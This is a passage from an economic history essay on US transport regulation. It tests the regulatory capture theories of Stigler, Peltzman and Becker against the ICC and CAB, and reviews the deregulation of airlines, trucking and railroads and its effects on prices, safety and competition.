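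Posner later suggested that aircraft manufacturers were also part of such a coalition. They may have sold more planes because the airlines competed on service instead of price. However, he offered no evidence that the manufacturers had lobbied for this arrangement. In the early 1970s the Board approved agreements to fly less, which also counts against the idea.

### Peltzman's model

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the trade-off between firms and their customers into mathematical form. His regulator wants the largest possible majority, M, meaning votes in favour minus votes against. M falls when the price, p, rises, and rises with the industry's profit, π. Profit depends on the price and on production costs, c. The regulator's problem is to

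maximise M(p, π), subject to π = f(p, c).

At the best price for the regulator,

−M_p / f_p = M_π.

Here M_p is the change in the majority when the price rises by a dollar, f_p is the extra profit from that increase, and M_π is the change in the majority when profit rises by a dollar. The equation means that the last dollar of profit wins as many votes from producers as it loses from consumers.

Suppose it costs an airline $20 to carry a passenger, and that it sells 100 tickets minus one for every dollar of the fare. Each dollar of profit wins the regulator one vote, and each dollar of the fare above $20 loses 20 votes. (All these figures are invented.)

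| Fare | Profit, and votes won | Votes lost | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $40 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
| $50 | 1,500 | 600 | 900 |
| $60 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

A monopoly would charge $60. The regulator stops at $50, because the next $10 would add only $100 to profits but lose him 200 votes. Peltzman's main result is that a regulator who wants votes will keep the price below the monopoly level as long as consumers react at all to higher prices, even if he mostly favours the industry. He will also not push the price down to cost if producers' support is worth anything to him.

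The model fits the airlines' modest profits but not the reason for them. In the example, profits are below the maximum because passengers pay less. Under the CAB, fares were high, but the airlines spent the money flying half-empty planes. The model doesn't account for money that neither the firms nor their customers keep.

Peltzman also used the model to explain cross-subsidy. A regulator who wants to limit opposition will spread the high cost of serving some customers across all of them. Short flights cost more per mile than long ones, so under the model, fares on long flights should be higher relative to cost. An ordinary monopoly would also raise its markup with distance, because cars and trains are weaker competitors on longer trips, but only up to about 600 miles, beyond which they hardly compete with airlines at all.

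Peltzman tested this with Theodore Keeler's cost estimates for 29 routes in 1968. The ratio of the fare to the cost of carrying one more passenger rose by about 12 per cent each time the distance doubled, and it rose just as fast above 600 miles as below. He expected this pattern from a regulator seeking votes.

By 1974 the pattern had vanished, because the CAB had tied fares to costs at every distance after its fare investigation. Peltzman admitted that his model did not explain this change, and joked that the Board was sacrificing political support to "the ghost of Pareto", a reference to the economist associated with efficiency. The Board's members may have accepted the economists' argument for basing fares on cost, a motive his theory does not allow for.

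He also acknowledged another failure of the model, which implies that regulators should tend to favour consumers in industries where average costs do not rise with output. Railroads, truckers and airlines were such industries, and he called their treatment as cartels "obviously troublesome". His prediction that regulators would favour producers more during a depression fits the record better, since Congress brought trucking and the airlines under federal control in the 1930s.

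### Becker on competing groups

In 1983 the economist Gary Becker considered the losing side in more detail. He described groups competing for influence, with the losers paying for the winners' gains. Regulation also wastes money, so the losers lose more than the winners gain. As the waste grows, each dollar the winners receive costs the losers more, which gives them a stronger reason to resist. Becker therefore expected political competition to favour less wasteful ways of helping an industry.

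In the earlier example, passengers lost $50 million and the airlines gained $40 million. If the airlines then waste $30 million on extra flights, they have only $10 million a year left to defend, while the passengers still have $50 million to recover. This is a good reason to expect weak support for the CAB by the 1970s, but it does less to explain why such a wasteful system lasted so long.

### Who should have gained, and who did?

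The table compares the theory, in its original and revised forms, with what happened to each group.

| Group | Expected under the theory | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckers with certificates | Protection from newcomers and high rates | They got both, and sold certificates for large sums | Good, although so many small firms should have struggled to organise |
| Trunk airlines | No new rivals, fixed fares and high profits | No new trunk airline and high fares, but modest profits | Good on entry, poor on profits |
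| Railroads | An ICC that served them | They lost traffic to trucks, often could not cut rates, and some went bankrupt | Poor for Stigler, and only partly repaired by the revisions |
| Unionised truck drivers | Little in Stigler's version; a share of the gain if they were well organised | They probably received more than the owners did | Good for the revised versions |
| Small towns | Some service at other customers' expense | They kept some unprofitable services, partly through open subsidies | Fair for Posner and Peltzman, but the amount is uncertain |

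The railroads are the hardest case for Stigler's theory. In 1971 he wrote that criticising the ICC for favouring railroads made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. The Penn Central railroad had gone bankrupt the year before. Peltzman later wrote in ProMarket that by then regulation no longer produced any rent for the railroads and mainly benefited the truckers and their unionised workers.

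Part of the difficulty is that Stigler treated "the industry" as a single group, a weakness Cary Coglianese points out in the same collection. The ICC regulated industries that wanted opposite things. Stigler's general principle, that the better-organised group wins, could still explain why the truckers did better than the railroads. But the railroads were few, large and experienced at lobbying, which should have helped them.

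Peltzman saw firsthand how the truckers made up for this. In 1970–71 he served on a government committee that was considering more competition between trucks and railroads. The truckers and the Teamsters lobbied hard against change. The railroads and their customers stood to gain but did not actively lobby for it. The plan went no further after Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, told the committee that most of the 435 House members had a few truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts.

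The truckers' case suggests that being spread across the country can be more useful to an industry than having few members. Stigler thought licensing was less common in occupations that worked mainly for businesses, because businesses have good reason to resist higher prices. Yet many of the truckers' customers were businesses, and they did little to resist. Some may have cared less because they could buy their own trucks. Peltzman thinks companies that have learned to work within one system may also be reluctant to risk another.

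### How much proof does a claim of capture need?

Stigler looked at who gained from a policy and inferred its purpose from that. He wrote, in a passage published in 1975 that Carpenter quotes in ProMarket, that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

Carpenter considers this a logical mistake. Suppose a drug regulator wants only to approve safe products. It will know more about a company that has sold medicines for thirty years than about one that has just started, so it may approve the older company's products more readily. The older company gains an advantage without having influenced anyone. Carpenter and Moss therefore require evidence that the industry intended and caused a shift away from the public interest.

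Simple caution about unfamiliar firms does not explain the decisions of the ICC and the CAB well. A merely cautious agency would have rejected applicants mainly because it doubted their fitness. But fitness was seldom the main obstacle for truckers, and both agencies also applied tests that protected existing firms from competent rivals.

The evidence of capture is stronger for the trucking law of 1935 and the airline law of 1938 than for most of what the agencies did afterwards, because intent is easier to prove for the statutes. Joseph Eastman openly wanted to protect the railroads when he drafted the trucking law, and the airlines seem to have asked for theirs. The 1887 Act, which seems to have been a bargain, is a weaker case. It is much harder to show that industry pressure changed the commissioners' later decisions, because they could often refuse an application simply by following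 the law.

Posner set a different standard for both the theory and the accusation. Showing that truckers gained from a law proves only that interest groups matter. To support Stigler, a study would also have to show that the theory could have been used to identify truckers as the likely winners in advance. None of the versions of the theory discussed here meets that standard for trucking, because each can explain the success of either a small group or a large one.

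Some recent critics doubt that any standard can identify capture. Ramanna argues in ProMarket that researchers cannot identify it without agreeing on what the public interest is, and that companies rarely leave clear evidence of how they influence a regulator. Carpenter suggests that it may be time to retire the word because people apply it too readily to decisions they dislike. The problem is less severe for the ICC and the CAB than for many other agencies. Few people of any political view would now defend a rule against carrying someone else's freight on an empty return trip.

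### What the theory leaves out

Andrei Shleifer, another contributor to the ProMarket collection, thinks Stigler identified probably the most important cause of bad regulation, but that ideology, ignorance and narrow goals also matter. Several transport decisions look more like the result of these other causes than like favours to industry. When the ICC refused to let railroads cut their rates, it was often applying a mistaken idea of cost. The CAB's early members believed they had to choose a middle way between monopoly and ruinous competition. That opinion was common in the 1930s and suited the airlines, so members who sincerely held it may not have needed much lobbying.

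Peltzman now thinks Stigler's theory explains how an agency behaves better than it explains why governments create or abolish one. Industries have often fought new regulation, including the consumer laws of the early twentieth century and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, and then gained influence over how agencies applied it. Trucking and the airlines were unusual because important parts of both industries supported federal control. They were also among the cases economists studied most. Posner complained that researchers picked industries that seemed from a distance to support the theory instead of drawing a random sample of laws. The theory's good fit in trucking is therefore weak evidence of how often industries acquire regulation elsewhere.

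## Why did Congress deregulate and then abolish the two agencies?

Congress deregulated transport because inflation and bankrupt railroads had made the old rules hard to defend, and because two presidents had appointed commissioners who were already relaxing them. The truckers' lobby, the unions and most of the large airlines fought the change. The airline law left the CAB so little to do that Congress also set a date for closing it, while the ICC still had enough work under the railroad and trucking laws to survive until 1995.

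Deregulation and abolition are hard to explain if the industries controlled their regulators. Truckers were still paying large sums for certificates in the late 1970s, which suggests that the protection was still valuable to them. If they were strong enough to obtain it in 1935, why could they not keep it?

### Bankrupt railroads and rising prices

The Penn Central's failure in 1970 was the largest bankruptcy in U.S. history up to then. Congress created Amtrak to take over the railroads' passenger trains, and in 1973 it began combining the Penn Central and other bankrupt lines into a new freight railroad, Conrail, which at first lost more than $30 million a quarter (Langlois 2021, *An Elephants' Graveyard*). The federal government now owned a railroad whose rates the ICC controlled, so it paid part of the cost of regulation from its own budget.

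The airlines lost about $100 million in 1974, after fuel prices rose, and looked as if they might follow the Penn Central railroad into bankruptcy. John Barnum, who was acting Secretary of Transportation in early 1975, recalls in FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998) that the leading figures on transport in Congress "wanted to avoid a Penn Central with wings".

Inflation mattered too, because it made any policy that promised lower prices attractive to politicians. Every president since Eisenhower had favoured deregulating trucking, according to Langlois, but none had managed it.

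### The Kennedy hearings

In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy became chairman of a minor subcommittee on administrative procedure. He hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, to run its staff. According to a Hoover Institution article, Breyer offered him a choice between airline regulation and procedural reforms arising from the Watergate scandal, and Kennedy chose the airlines. Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation* repeats a Teamsters lobbyist's explanation for the choice, which was that the airlines had much weaker defenders in Washington than the trucking industry did.

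The hearings opened in February 1975. In *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, Kennedy (1976) counted ten days of testimony from 72 witnesses, along with questionnaires sent to every airline and to the Board. Barnum testified first for the Ford administration. He admits that he and Breyer wrote both Kennedy's questions and his own answers the night before.

The hearings were therefore closer to a prosecution than a neutral inquiry. But the airlines and the Board had every chance to reply, and they could not convincingly explain why flights within California and Texas cost so much less than interstate flights of the same length. According to the Hoover article, only the industry and its regulator testified in defense of the existing system.

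The airlines also damaged their own credibility. In 1974 the president of the Air Transport Association, which represented the trunk airlines, told Congress that a bill to relax charter flight rules would be "the beginning of the end" of the air transport system. The bill did not pass, but the Board relaxed the rules anyway, and United gained more than any other company. A year later the association warned that Kennedy's proposals would eliminate 272 non-stop trunk routes and raise federal subsidies from $70 million a year to more than $1 billion.

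Kennedy's subcommittee could publicise the problem, but authority over airline legislation belonged to Senator Howard Cannon, who chaired the aviation subcommittee and was suspicious of deregulation. He was already annoyed with the Board, which in January 1975 had suspended discount fares proposed by United, American and TWA. The Hoover article suggests that he held his own hearings so that Kennedy would not upstage him. By 1977 the two men were sponsoring a reform bill together.

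### Commissioners who changed sides

A president could change a commission by appointing new members as terms ended. In 1975 Ford made John Robson, a lawyer with few fixed views on airlines, chairman of the CAB. That July, a group of CAB staff recommended ending the Board's control over entry, exit and fares within three to five years. Roy Pulsifer, who led the group, had come to this view by reading the economists' work.

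Some of the staff had lost faith in their work. J. Michael Roach, a lawyer at the Board, once had to write its reasons for giving a route to an airline. Nobody told him anything except the airline's name, so he made up some reasons, and the Board did not change a word. Roach concluded that it was that airline's turn. The Hoover article takes this story from Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's history of deregulation. It is only one case, but it suggests that long hearings did not always decide which airline won a route.

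In 1977 President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist and a leading authority on regulation, to succeed Robson. Kahn explains in *The Theory and Application of Regulation* (1986) that he intended to move slowly, both out of caution and to let the airlines get used to competition after four decades in a "protectionist hothouse". Within months he found that partial deregulation "created more problems than it solved".

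The phrase "public convenience and necessity" was vague enough to let the Board admit more competitors, and opponents of a new law cited this as a reason not to pass one. Senator Daniel Inouye told the pilots' union in May 1977 that Congress could get better results from the existing system, a case he set out in *Floor Remarks on Airline Reform* (1977). Barnum thought this disingenuous, because the statute, court precedents and the Board's bureaucracy all limited what a chairman could do. A later chairman could also have reversed Kahn's policy.

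Langlois thinks that the reformers who had joined the Board delayed helping cargo airlines so that Congress would have to act. The Board had already refused, in 1975, to let Federal Express, then a young parcel company, fly five larger jets. The company was using an exemption for small planes, and on its busiest routes it had to fly several side by side. Congress deregulated air cargo in November 1977, a year before passenger flights.

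The ICC changed in much the same way, as Ford and Carter filled it with members who favoured competition. The truckers' allies in Congress had been good at blocking bills, but this no longer protected the truckers once the commission itself began granting more certificates. The truckers now needed Congress to pass a law restraining the ICC, and Carter threatened to veto any bill that did not deregulate enough.

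### What the laws changed

The Railroad Revitalization and Regulatory Reform Act of 1976 was mainly about launching Conrail. It also limited the ICC's control over high rates to traffic where a railroad had "market dominance", meaning no effective competition. But Congress left the commission to decide how to test for market dominance. According to a 1978 article that the Cato Institute has republished, the commission's criteria were so strict that they defeated much of the law's purpose.

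The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the Board's control of entry and fares by 1983, and in the meantime reduced its discretion over mergers, charters and agreements between airlines. The Act guaranteed service to small towns, with an open subsidy where necessary. The Board had to state which service it was paying for and how much it cost, which it had never had to do when it relied on high fares elsewhere to support unprofitable flights.

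Congress kept certificates for trucking but changed who had to prove what. The table compares the ICC's traditional practice with the Motor Carrier Act of 1980.

| Issue | Traditional practice | After the 1980 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The applicant proved it | The applicant still proved it |
| Need for the service | The applicant showed a public need that existing truckers were not meeting | The applicant's supporters showed "a useful public purpose, responsive to a public demand or need" |
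| Public convenience and necessity | The applicant proved that the service met this standard | The ICC had to grant the certificate unless protesters proved that the service was inconsistent with it |
| Traffic lost by existing truckers | Could justify a refusal | Could not justify a refusal by itself |
| Who could protest | Any interested trucker | Generally, only truckers with the right to carry that freight who had carried it or actively sought it in the past year |

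Suppose a new firm wants to haul furniture from Atlanta to Dallas, and ten truckers already hold certificates for the route. Under the old practice, all ten could protest. If seven of them have neither carried nor sought furniture on the route for a year, those seven would ordinarily have no right to protest under the new law. The other three would have to show that a fourth active competitor would harm the public, and proving that they would lose customers would not be enough.

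Some applicants had to prove only that they were fit, including truckers who wanted to serve a town without regular service, replace an abandoned railroad or carry small parcels. The Act also gave the ICC 180 days to abolish the rules that forced trucks through particular cities. It required a quick procedure for adding return trips and new kinds of goods to an existing certificate, and let companies carry freight for wholly owned affiliates. Truckers could raise or lower a rate by 10 per cent without the ICC suspending it, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Motor Carrier Act*, and after 1984 rate bureaus could no longer discuss or vote on rates that involved only one carrier.

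Congress did not give the reformers everything they wanted. In the Act, it told the ICC not to exceed its powers and barred it from deciding applications on the basis of general findings about the industry, so the commission could not declare once and for all that more competition was good for the public. These clauses look like concessions to truckers who feared what the ICC might do on its own.

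Later in 1980, the Staggers Rail Act let railroads set most of their own rates and made it much easier for them to abandon lines. The ICC kept control over rates where a railroad had market dominance. After the act, about 60 per cent of rail traffic moved at market rates.

### Who fought the change?

A 1977 round table on airline reform lists most major airlines, their financial advisers and organised labour among the opponents. United, the largest airline, had come out in favour of reform in 1975. It had received almost no new routes in eight years and expected to do better in an open market. The pilots' union had a great deal to lose, but it had no full-time lobbyist. The economist Gary McDonnell has suggested that the unions expected the airlines to lobby for them.

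The truckers and the Teamsters were better organised and lobbied hard against the 1980 Act. They and others who wanted to keep the system predicted chaos and ruinous competition, followed by monopoly. After Congress passed the Act, trade associations challenged the ICC's rules for applying it in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (U.S. Court of Appeals, Fifth Circuit, 1982), in which counsel for the Teamsters appeared.

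The main dispute over railroad deregulation was among customers. Carter's transportation secretary, Brock Adams, proposed a bill that would have eliminated most of the ICC's work. Shippers who had little choice of railroad objected, while many others supported reform because they expected lower rates. The exception for market dominance was a compromise between the two groups.

### Did ideas defeat the interest groups?

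In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Derthick and Quirk examined airlines, trucking and telecommunications and concluded that ideas had mattered more than political scientists expected. Economists of different political views agreed that these industries did not need protection, and officials and politicians came to accept this view. According to Notice & Comment's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas*, they were struck that powerful industries and their unions had fought as hard as they could and still lost.

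When politicians were looking for a response to inflation, they already had a detailed proposal for deregulation. Breyer built the Kennedy hearings on research, Pulsifer changed his mind because of it, and Kahn had written some of it.

But the economist Lucile Keyes had criticised the limits on airline entry in 1949, and others had attacked trucking regulation since soon after 1935. Such criticism had failed to persuade Congress for decades, so it cannot by itself explain why Congress acted between 1978 and 1980. It also explains less about railroads, which Derthick and Quirk did not study. Railroad bankruptcies would have forced Congress to do something even if no economist had written about them, although it tried consolidation and public money before freer rates.

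### Had regulation stopped paying?

In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) tried to show that interest groups could still explain deregulation. If regulation survives because it produces rents for organised groups, it should become vulnerable when costs absorb those rents, because politicians then gain little by defending it.

The railroads fit this argument well. Regulation had become unprofitable for them by the early 1970s, and they decided to support reform. Peltzman thought the airlines fit too. He estimated that regulation had been worth about 10 per cent of revenue to the airlines and their workers until the late 1960s, after which the cost of flying half-empty planes wore away the gain.

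Peltzman conceded that trucking does not fit this explanation. Union drivers were still earning more than 30 per cent above the competitive wage, and he thought the premium was growing. Trucking companies were also still benefiting from regulation, since their share prices fell on news of reform.

When Peltzman presented his work, the economists Roger Noll and Michael Levine disputed even the cases that seemed to fit, as Baily (1989) reports in *Summary of the Papers*. They argued that the railroads had been losing money for years before Congress deregulated them, so the loss of their rents does not explain the timing. They also argued that the airlines' gains from regulation were rising when it ended.

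Most airlines behaved as if they had something to protect, whoever was right about their gains. This damages Peltzman's argument but does not quite refute it, because an airline that earns only a normal profit may still fear losing money when its planes, routes and labour contracts all suit the old rules. His argument does require the airlines' resistance to have been weak, though, and United's defection is better evidence of that than their modest profits.

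### Did some of the winners change sides?

A simpler version of the same idea explains deregulation by which companies came to want it. Robert Litan, in *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, thinks interest groups can explain reform of the railroads and air cargo, where the affected industries wanted it, but not of trucking or passenger airlines.

He is right about the railroads, but his account of air cargo is too simple. Most of the large certificated carriers opposed deregulation, and Federal Express was a newcomer campaigning against the Board's rules. Barnum could not persuade Flying Tigers, then the largest all-cargo airline, that deregulation would benefit it, although the airline later made a great deal of money as a result.

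One large passenger airline broke with the rest of the industry to support deregulation, and a few outsiders such as Southwest also supported it. They weakened the industry's opposition but did not outweigh it. In trucking, the industry's main lobby and its union both opposed deregulation until the end.

### Can the public win?

Levine was more hopeful in *Revisionism Revised?* (1981). He had earlier written that Congress passed the 1938 Act largely because the airlines asked for it, but he now thought Congress had been trying to serve the public and had made a mistake. So many businesses were failing during the Depression that legislators could honestly believe open competition would ruin a young industry. The airlines took advantage of this existing belief. Senator McCarran, who managed the bill, denied that it would freeze existing airlines in place.

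Levine argued that a mistake of this kind can last because voters know little about it, but that politicians can gain by correcting it once researchers and public hearings make the harm easier to see. He pointed out that the main beneficiaries of airline reform were occasional travellers, who were not organised, while frequent business travellers stood to lose some convenience. The CAB also ended up supporting its own abolition, which would not be expected of an agency that served the industry or sought power for itself.

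The airlines fit this theory well because anyone could understand a half-price ticket to San Francisco. Trucking fits less well because few voters ever saw a freight bill, so Carter had to show them the cost by talking about food prices and trucks "rattling back and forth empty". Publicity had even less to do with railroad deregulation, since Congress was responding to a crisis it was already paying for.

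Levine had argued for deregulation since 1965, and his claim that Congress made a mistake is nearly as hard to disprove as the claim that the industry got what it wanted. He also has to explain why correcting the mistake took forty years. Still, his account explains the behaviour of Kahn and Cannon better than Stigler's does.

How well each explanation works depends on the industry. Lost rents best explain railroad deregulation, while publicity and divisions within the industry explain much of airline deregulation. For trucking, the President's power of appointment was probably decisive. Truckers had relied on commissioners who used a vague law to keep competitors out, and new commissioners could admit those competitors under the same law.

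### Why did only one agency have an end date?

Once Congress had decided to end the CAB's control of routes and fares by 1983, a permanent board would have had little left to do, and other departments could take over the rest. A fixed closing date also helped the airlines plan. A White House paper from October 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had made this argument for a five-year timetable, which was meant to calm fears of chaos. The fixed date also meant that anyone who wanted to save the Board would have had to get a new law through Congress. The Board closed on schedule at the end of 1984.

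In 1980 Congress reduced the ICC's powers but did not plan to end them. The trucking law provided for congressional hearings at least once a year for five years, which suggests that Congress expected the commission to continue. Truckers still needed certificates, rate bureaus still needed supervision, and the ICC kept control of contract truckers' minimum rates. Above all, shippers who depended on one railroad wanted someone to protect them from high rates. The airlines had no comparable group of large, organised customers.

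American Heritage exaggerates when it claims that the ICC had "had nothing to do for twenty years" by the time it closed. The main railroad and trucking reforms were only fifteen years old, and about 40 per cent of rail traffic still moved on routes where a railroad could have market dominance. But much of the agency's trucking work had lost its purpose. Certificates were easy to get and worthless to a buyer, so truckers had little reason to defend the agency that issued them. Captive rail shippers still had a reason to want a regulator, so when Congress passed the ICC Termination Act in 1995, it gave a smaller successor agency the job of protecting them.

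## What happened to prices, service and safety after deregulation?

Air fares and freight rates fell after deregulation, and flying and trucking became safer. It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to deregulation, because air fares had been falling just as fast before 1978. Critics have a stronger case about competition, because mergers have left a few large companies with most of the air and rail traffic, and some of their customers have little choice of carrier.

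### Air fares were already falling

In the ten years after 1978, the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.0 per cent a year after inflation. Borenstein and Rose note that it had fallen by 2.1 per cent a year in the ten years before, when traffic was also growing faster. Airlines had been buying larger and faster planes under the CAB, which would probably have kept making flights cheaper. Comparing fares in 1978 with fares today may therefore overstate how much deregulation saved passengers.

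The comparison can also miss savings. *Deregulation and Re-Regulation of Transportation* (Moore, 1982) reports that fuel prices doubled in 1979, and the Board would very likely have let airlines raise fares to cover the cost.

Winston (1998), in *U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation*, explains that the proper test is to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what prices, costs and service would have been if regulation had continued. Morrison and Winston (1986), in *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation*, compared how well off people were under the actual system with how well off they would have been under another system at the same time, a rule quoted in the Japanese article *航空規制緩和の経済的効果*. They estimated that lower fares and better service were worth about $6 billion a year to travellers, and that airlines earned $2.5 billion a year more. Both sides could gain because regulation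 had been wasting money on half-empty planes.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Airline Deregulation* reports a later estimate by the same two economists that fares were 22 per cent lower than they would have been under regulation.

Another way to estimate what fares would have been under regulation is to use the CAB's fare formula, which the Department of Transportation still updates for changes in airlines' costs and productivity. In 1980 average fares in the 100 largest markets were 13 per cent below the formula, according to Moore. By 2011 fares were 26 per cent below it, a difference Borenstein and Rose value at about $31 billion a year to passengers, but they explain how easily this result changes. The table starts with a formula fare of $100 and an actual fare of $74.

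| Adjustment to the formula | Formula fare | Actual fare compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 26% lower |
| Add 8.7% for productivity gains that deregulation caused | $109 | 32% lower |
| Subtract 15% for discounts that airlines already gave in 1977 | $85 | 13% lower |
| Assume airlines fill 83% of seats, as in 2011, instead of 55% | $73 | 1% higher |

(The 8.7 per cent comes from a study of fares up to 1993, so it may not suit 2011.)

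The first adjustment has some support. The Cato Institute's *Airline Productivity under Deregulation* reports that the trunk airlines' productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year in 1970–75 and by 4.9 per cent a year in 1976–80, when the Board was relaxing its rules. But the earlier period included a fuel crisis and a recession, which would have held productivity down under any rules.

Passengers may have gained despite the last row of the table, because price competition largely caused the fuller planes. Still, they put up with more crowding in exchange for the lower fare, and better booking software would have filled some of the seats anyway. The Board might also have improved its methods if it had survived. Borenstein and Rose nevertheless found little reason to second-guess deregulation. Fares are probably lower than they would have been under regulation, but 26 per cent is not a firm estimate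 of the difference.

The gains were uneven. Fares fell more on long routes than on short ones, and in 2011 nearly a third of economy passengers paid more than the formula fare for their route. By then, airlines charged passengers on the same flight very different prices, depending on when they booked and which restrictions they accepted.

The number of domestic flights nearly doubled between 1984 and 2011, and the number of routes with non-stop service rose by more than 60 per cent. Many passengers now travel through hubs, airports where an airline gathers travellers from many cities and transfers them to other flights. But after adjusting for longer trips, Borenstein and Rose found that a smaller share of passengers changed planes in 2011 than in 1979. Passengers lost legroom, meals and the empty seat next to them. The share of flights that were cancelled, diverted or more than 15 minutes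 late rose from about 20 per cent in 1988 to 27 per cent in 2000, and was the same in 2007.

### Railroads earned more while charging less

The railroads recovered more strongly. *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* (Winston, 2005) reports that their return on equity rose from an average of less than 3 per cent a year in the 1970s to 10.7 per cent in the 1990s. By 2002 the cost of moving a ton of freight one mile had fallen by 69 per cent after inflation, and rates by 65 per cent.

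Part of that fall came from railroads carrying a growing proportion of coal, grain and other bulk freight, which is cheap to move. The average rate would therefore have dropped even if no customer had paid less. Winston cites a survey of the evidence by Jerry Ellig, who attributed at least a third of the fall to the Staggers Act. A third of 65 per cent is about 22 per cent, so Winston concludes that deregulation lowered rates by more than 20 per cent on average.

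Much of the saving came from things the ICC had discouraged or prevented. Railroads cut their track from 270,000 miles to 170,000, and each remaining mile carried more than twice as much freight. They also signed contracts with individual customers. A company that sent freight in both directions, for example, could get a discount for saving the railroad an empty return trip. Before deregulation, a railroad that bought larger freight cars might want to cut its rates to fill them, but the ICC often objected. Winston presumes the ICC was protecting railroads that had not bought such cars.

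Both the railroads and their customers did better after deregulation, although some economists had expected the railroads to raise their rates. These gains suggest that the ICC had been hurting both, which is further evidence against the idea that it served the railroads. They don't show what the commissioners intended.

### Trucking rates fell as new firms arrived

In trucking, revenue per ton for full truckloads fell by 22 per cent between 1979–80 and 1986, according to Moore. Rates for smaller shipments fell by as much as 10 to 20 per cent by October 1983. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they also reflect a deep recession and changes in fuel prices. Part of the saving came from lower wages for drivers. But truck rates for frozen fruit and vegetables fell by 19 per cent when those goods were deregulated in the 1950s, a similar drop that the economy of the 1980s cannot explain.

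The number of licensed trucking carriers rose from 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990. In 1987 truckers filed over 9,500 applications, and rivals protested only 56 of them. Many carriers of smaller shipments left the industry, but the large survivors expanded into each other's regions. The speed of entry is good evidence that the ICC had been keeping out firms that could operate profitably.

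Moore also credits transport reform with helping to reduce the cost of moving and storing goods from 14 per cent of national output in 1981 to 10.8 per cent in 1987. The saving from deregulation was probably smaller than this drop suggests. Quicker and more reliable deliveries let companies hold less stock, but holding stock would also have become cheaper as interest rates fell from their exceptionally high level in 1981. Moore's survey figure is even less useful, because in 1982 he wrote that 65 per cent of 2,200 manufacturers were paying lower trucking rates, but in 1991 he gave what appears to be the same result for rail.

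### Did competition make transport more dangerous?

Opponents of deregulation warned that companies short of money would neglect maintenance and training. Congress had left the safety rules in place, and airline accident rates continued to fall after 1978, as they had before. But the trend alone cannot rule out that rates would have fallen faster under the CAB.

A better test is whether airlines in financial trouble have more accidents. Some of the studies that Borenstein and Rose review found that an airline's finances may affect its safety record, particularly a small airline's. Another found that airlines went somewhat longer between engine overhauls after deregulation. The studies did not find that safety had declined overall. The warning was therefore plausible, but something seems to have prevented the harm.

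Fear of losing customers may have helped keep airlines safe. Morrison and Winston (1989), in *Enhancing the Performance of the Deregulated Air Transportation System*, studied 3,593 round trips that passengers took on five routes in 1983. Travellers avoided an airline that had had a fatal accident in the previous six months as if its ticket cost $78 more. Other research that Borenstein and Rose cite found that most accidents had little or no measurable effect on later demand. The reaction may depend on what an accident reveals about the airline. ValuJet lost a quarter of its market value in the month after its 1996 crash in the Everglades. Federal inspectors were at work throughout, so we can't tell from this evidence how safe airlines would have been if concern for their reputations had been the only check on them.

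Arizona deregulated trucking within its borders in 1981, and its accident rates followed the same trend as those of other western states. A California study that Moore cites found that safety depended closely on the number of inspections but not on economic regulation. The national fatal accident rate for large trucks fell after reform.

Deregulation may have improved railroad safety directly. Railroads that had been too poor to maintain their track could afford to strengthen it, and Winston says this reduced derailments. Scribner also reports a steep decline in train accidents since 1980.

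### Small cities and captive shippers

Critics of deregulation, including the law professors Paul Dempsey and Ganesh Sitaraman, argue that it favoured customers who had a choice of carrier over those who did not. Small cities were an early example. Even Moore admits that supporters of deregulation underestimated how many small communities would temporarily lose service as airlines moved planes to more profitable routes.

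Total service held up better than critics feared. Between 1977 and 1980, weekly departures from the smallest airports hardly changed, and those from the next smallest group fell by only 3.5 per cent. Commuter airlines with small propeller planes had replaced many of the larger carriers' flights. Their schedules were more convenient, but the planes were less comfortable and possibly less safe, and several of these airlines closed in 1981 when an air traffic controllers' strike forced them to cut flights. The figures end only two years after the Act, and Congress was subsidising flights to some small towns, so they do not show what competition alone would have provided in the long run.

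Captive shippers have a more lasting complaint, that railroads exploit their lack of alternatives. These customers, often producers of coal, grain or other bulk goods in the West and Midwest, can use only one or two railroads and have no waterway nearby. Scribner calls the claim baseless, but Winston, who also favours deregulation, accepts that large shippers on busy routes have negotiated lower rates than small shippers on quiet ones.

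Captive shippers still have some legal protection where a railroad has market dominance, but they can challenge a rate only if it exceeds 180 per cent of the railroad's variable cost, the cost that changes with how much it carries. Winston thinks these limits contributed almost nothing to the fall in rates and would abolish them. But average rates can fall without helping a shipper who has no alternative, so the fall is a weak argument for removing that shipper's only protection.

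Mergers have made the shippers' complaint more serious. By 1999 they had reduced the large US railroads to four, two in the East and two in the West, and a further merger is now pending. Two railroads can still compete hard. Darius Gaskins, an economist who chaired the ICC and later ran the Burlington Northern railroad, had taught his students that two rivals could easily keep prices high, but found as a chief executive that they often competed fiercely. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his experience does not apply to shippers served by only one railroad.

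### Did the airlines become a cartel again?

Forty-seven new airlines had joined the industry by 1984. Most soon failed or were bought by rivals, and only two of the airlines that began interstate service in those years were still flying about three decades later. Another eighteen independent airlines started between 1993 and 1995, and only two were left by 2012. The Roosevelt Institute's *Airline Consolidation, Merger Retrospectives, and Oil Price Pass-Through* (2018) describes how six of the older airlines merged into three within ten years, with Southwest the only low-cost airline still competing nationally.

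Critics had worried for years that large airlines would reduce competition. The American Prospect asked whether the advantages of large airlines, including frequent-flyer schemes and control of hubs, would turn the industry into "a series of shared monopolies".

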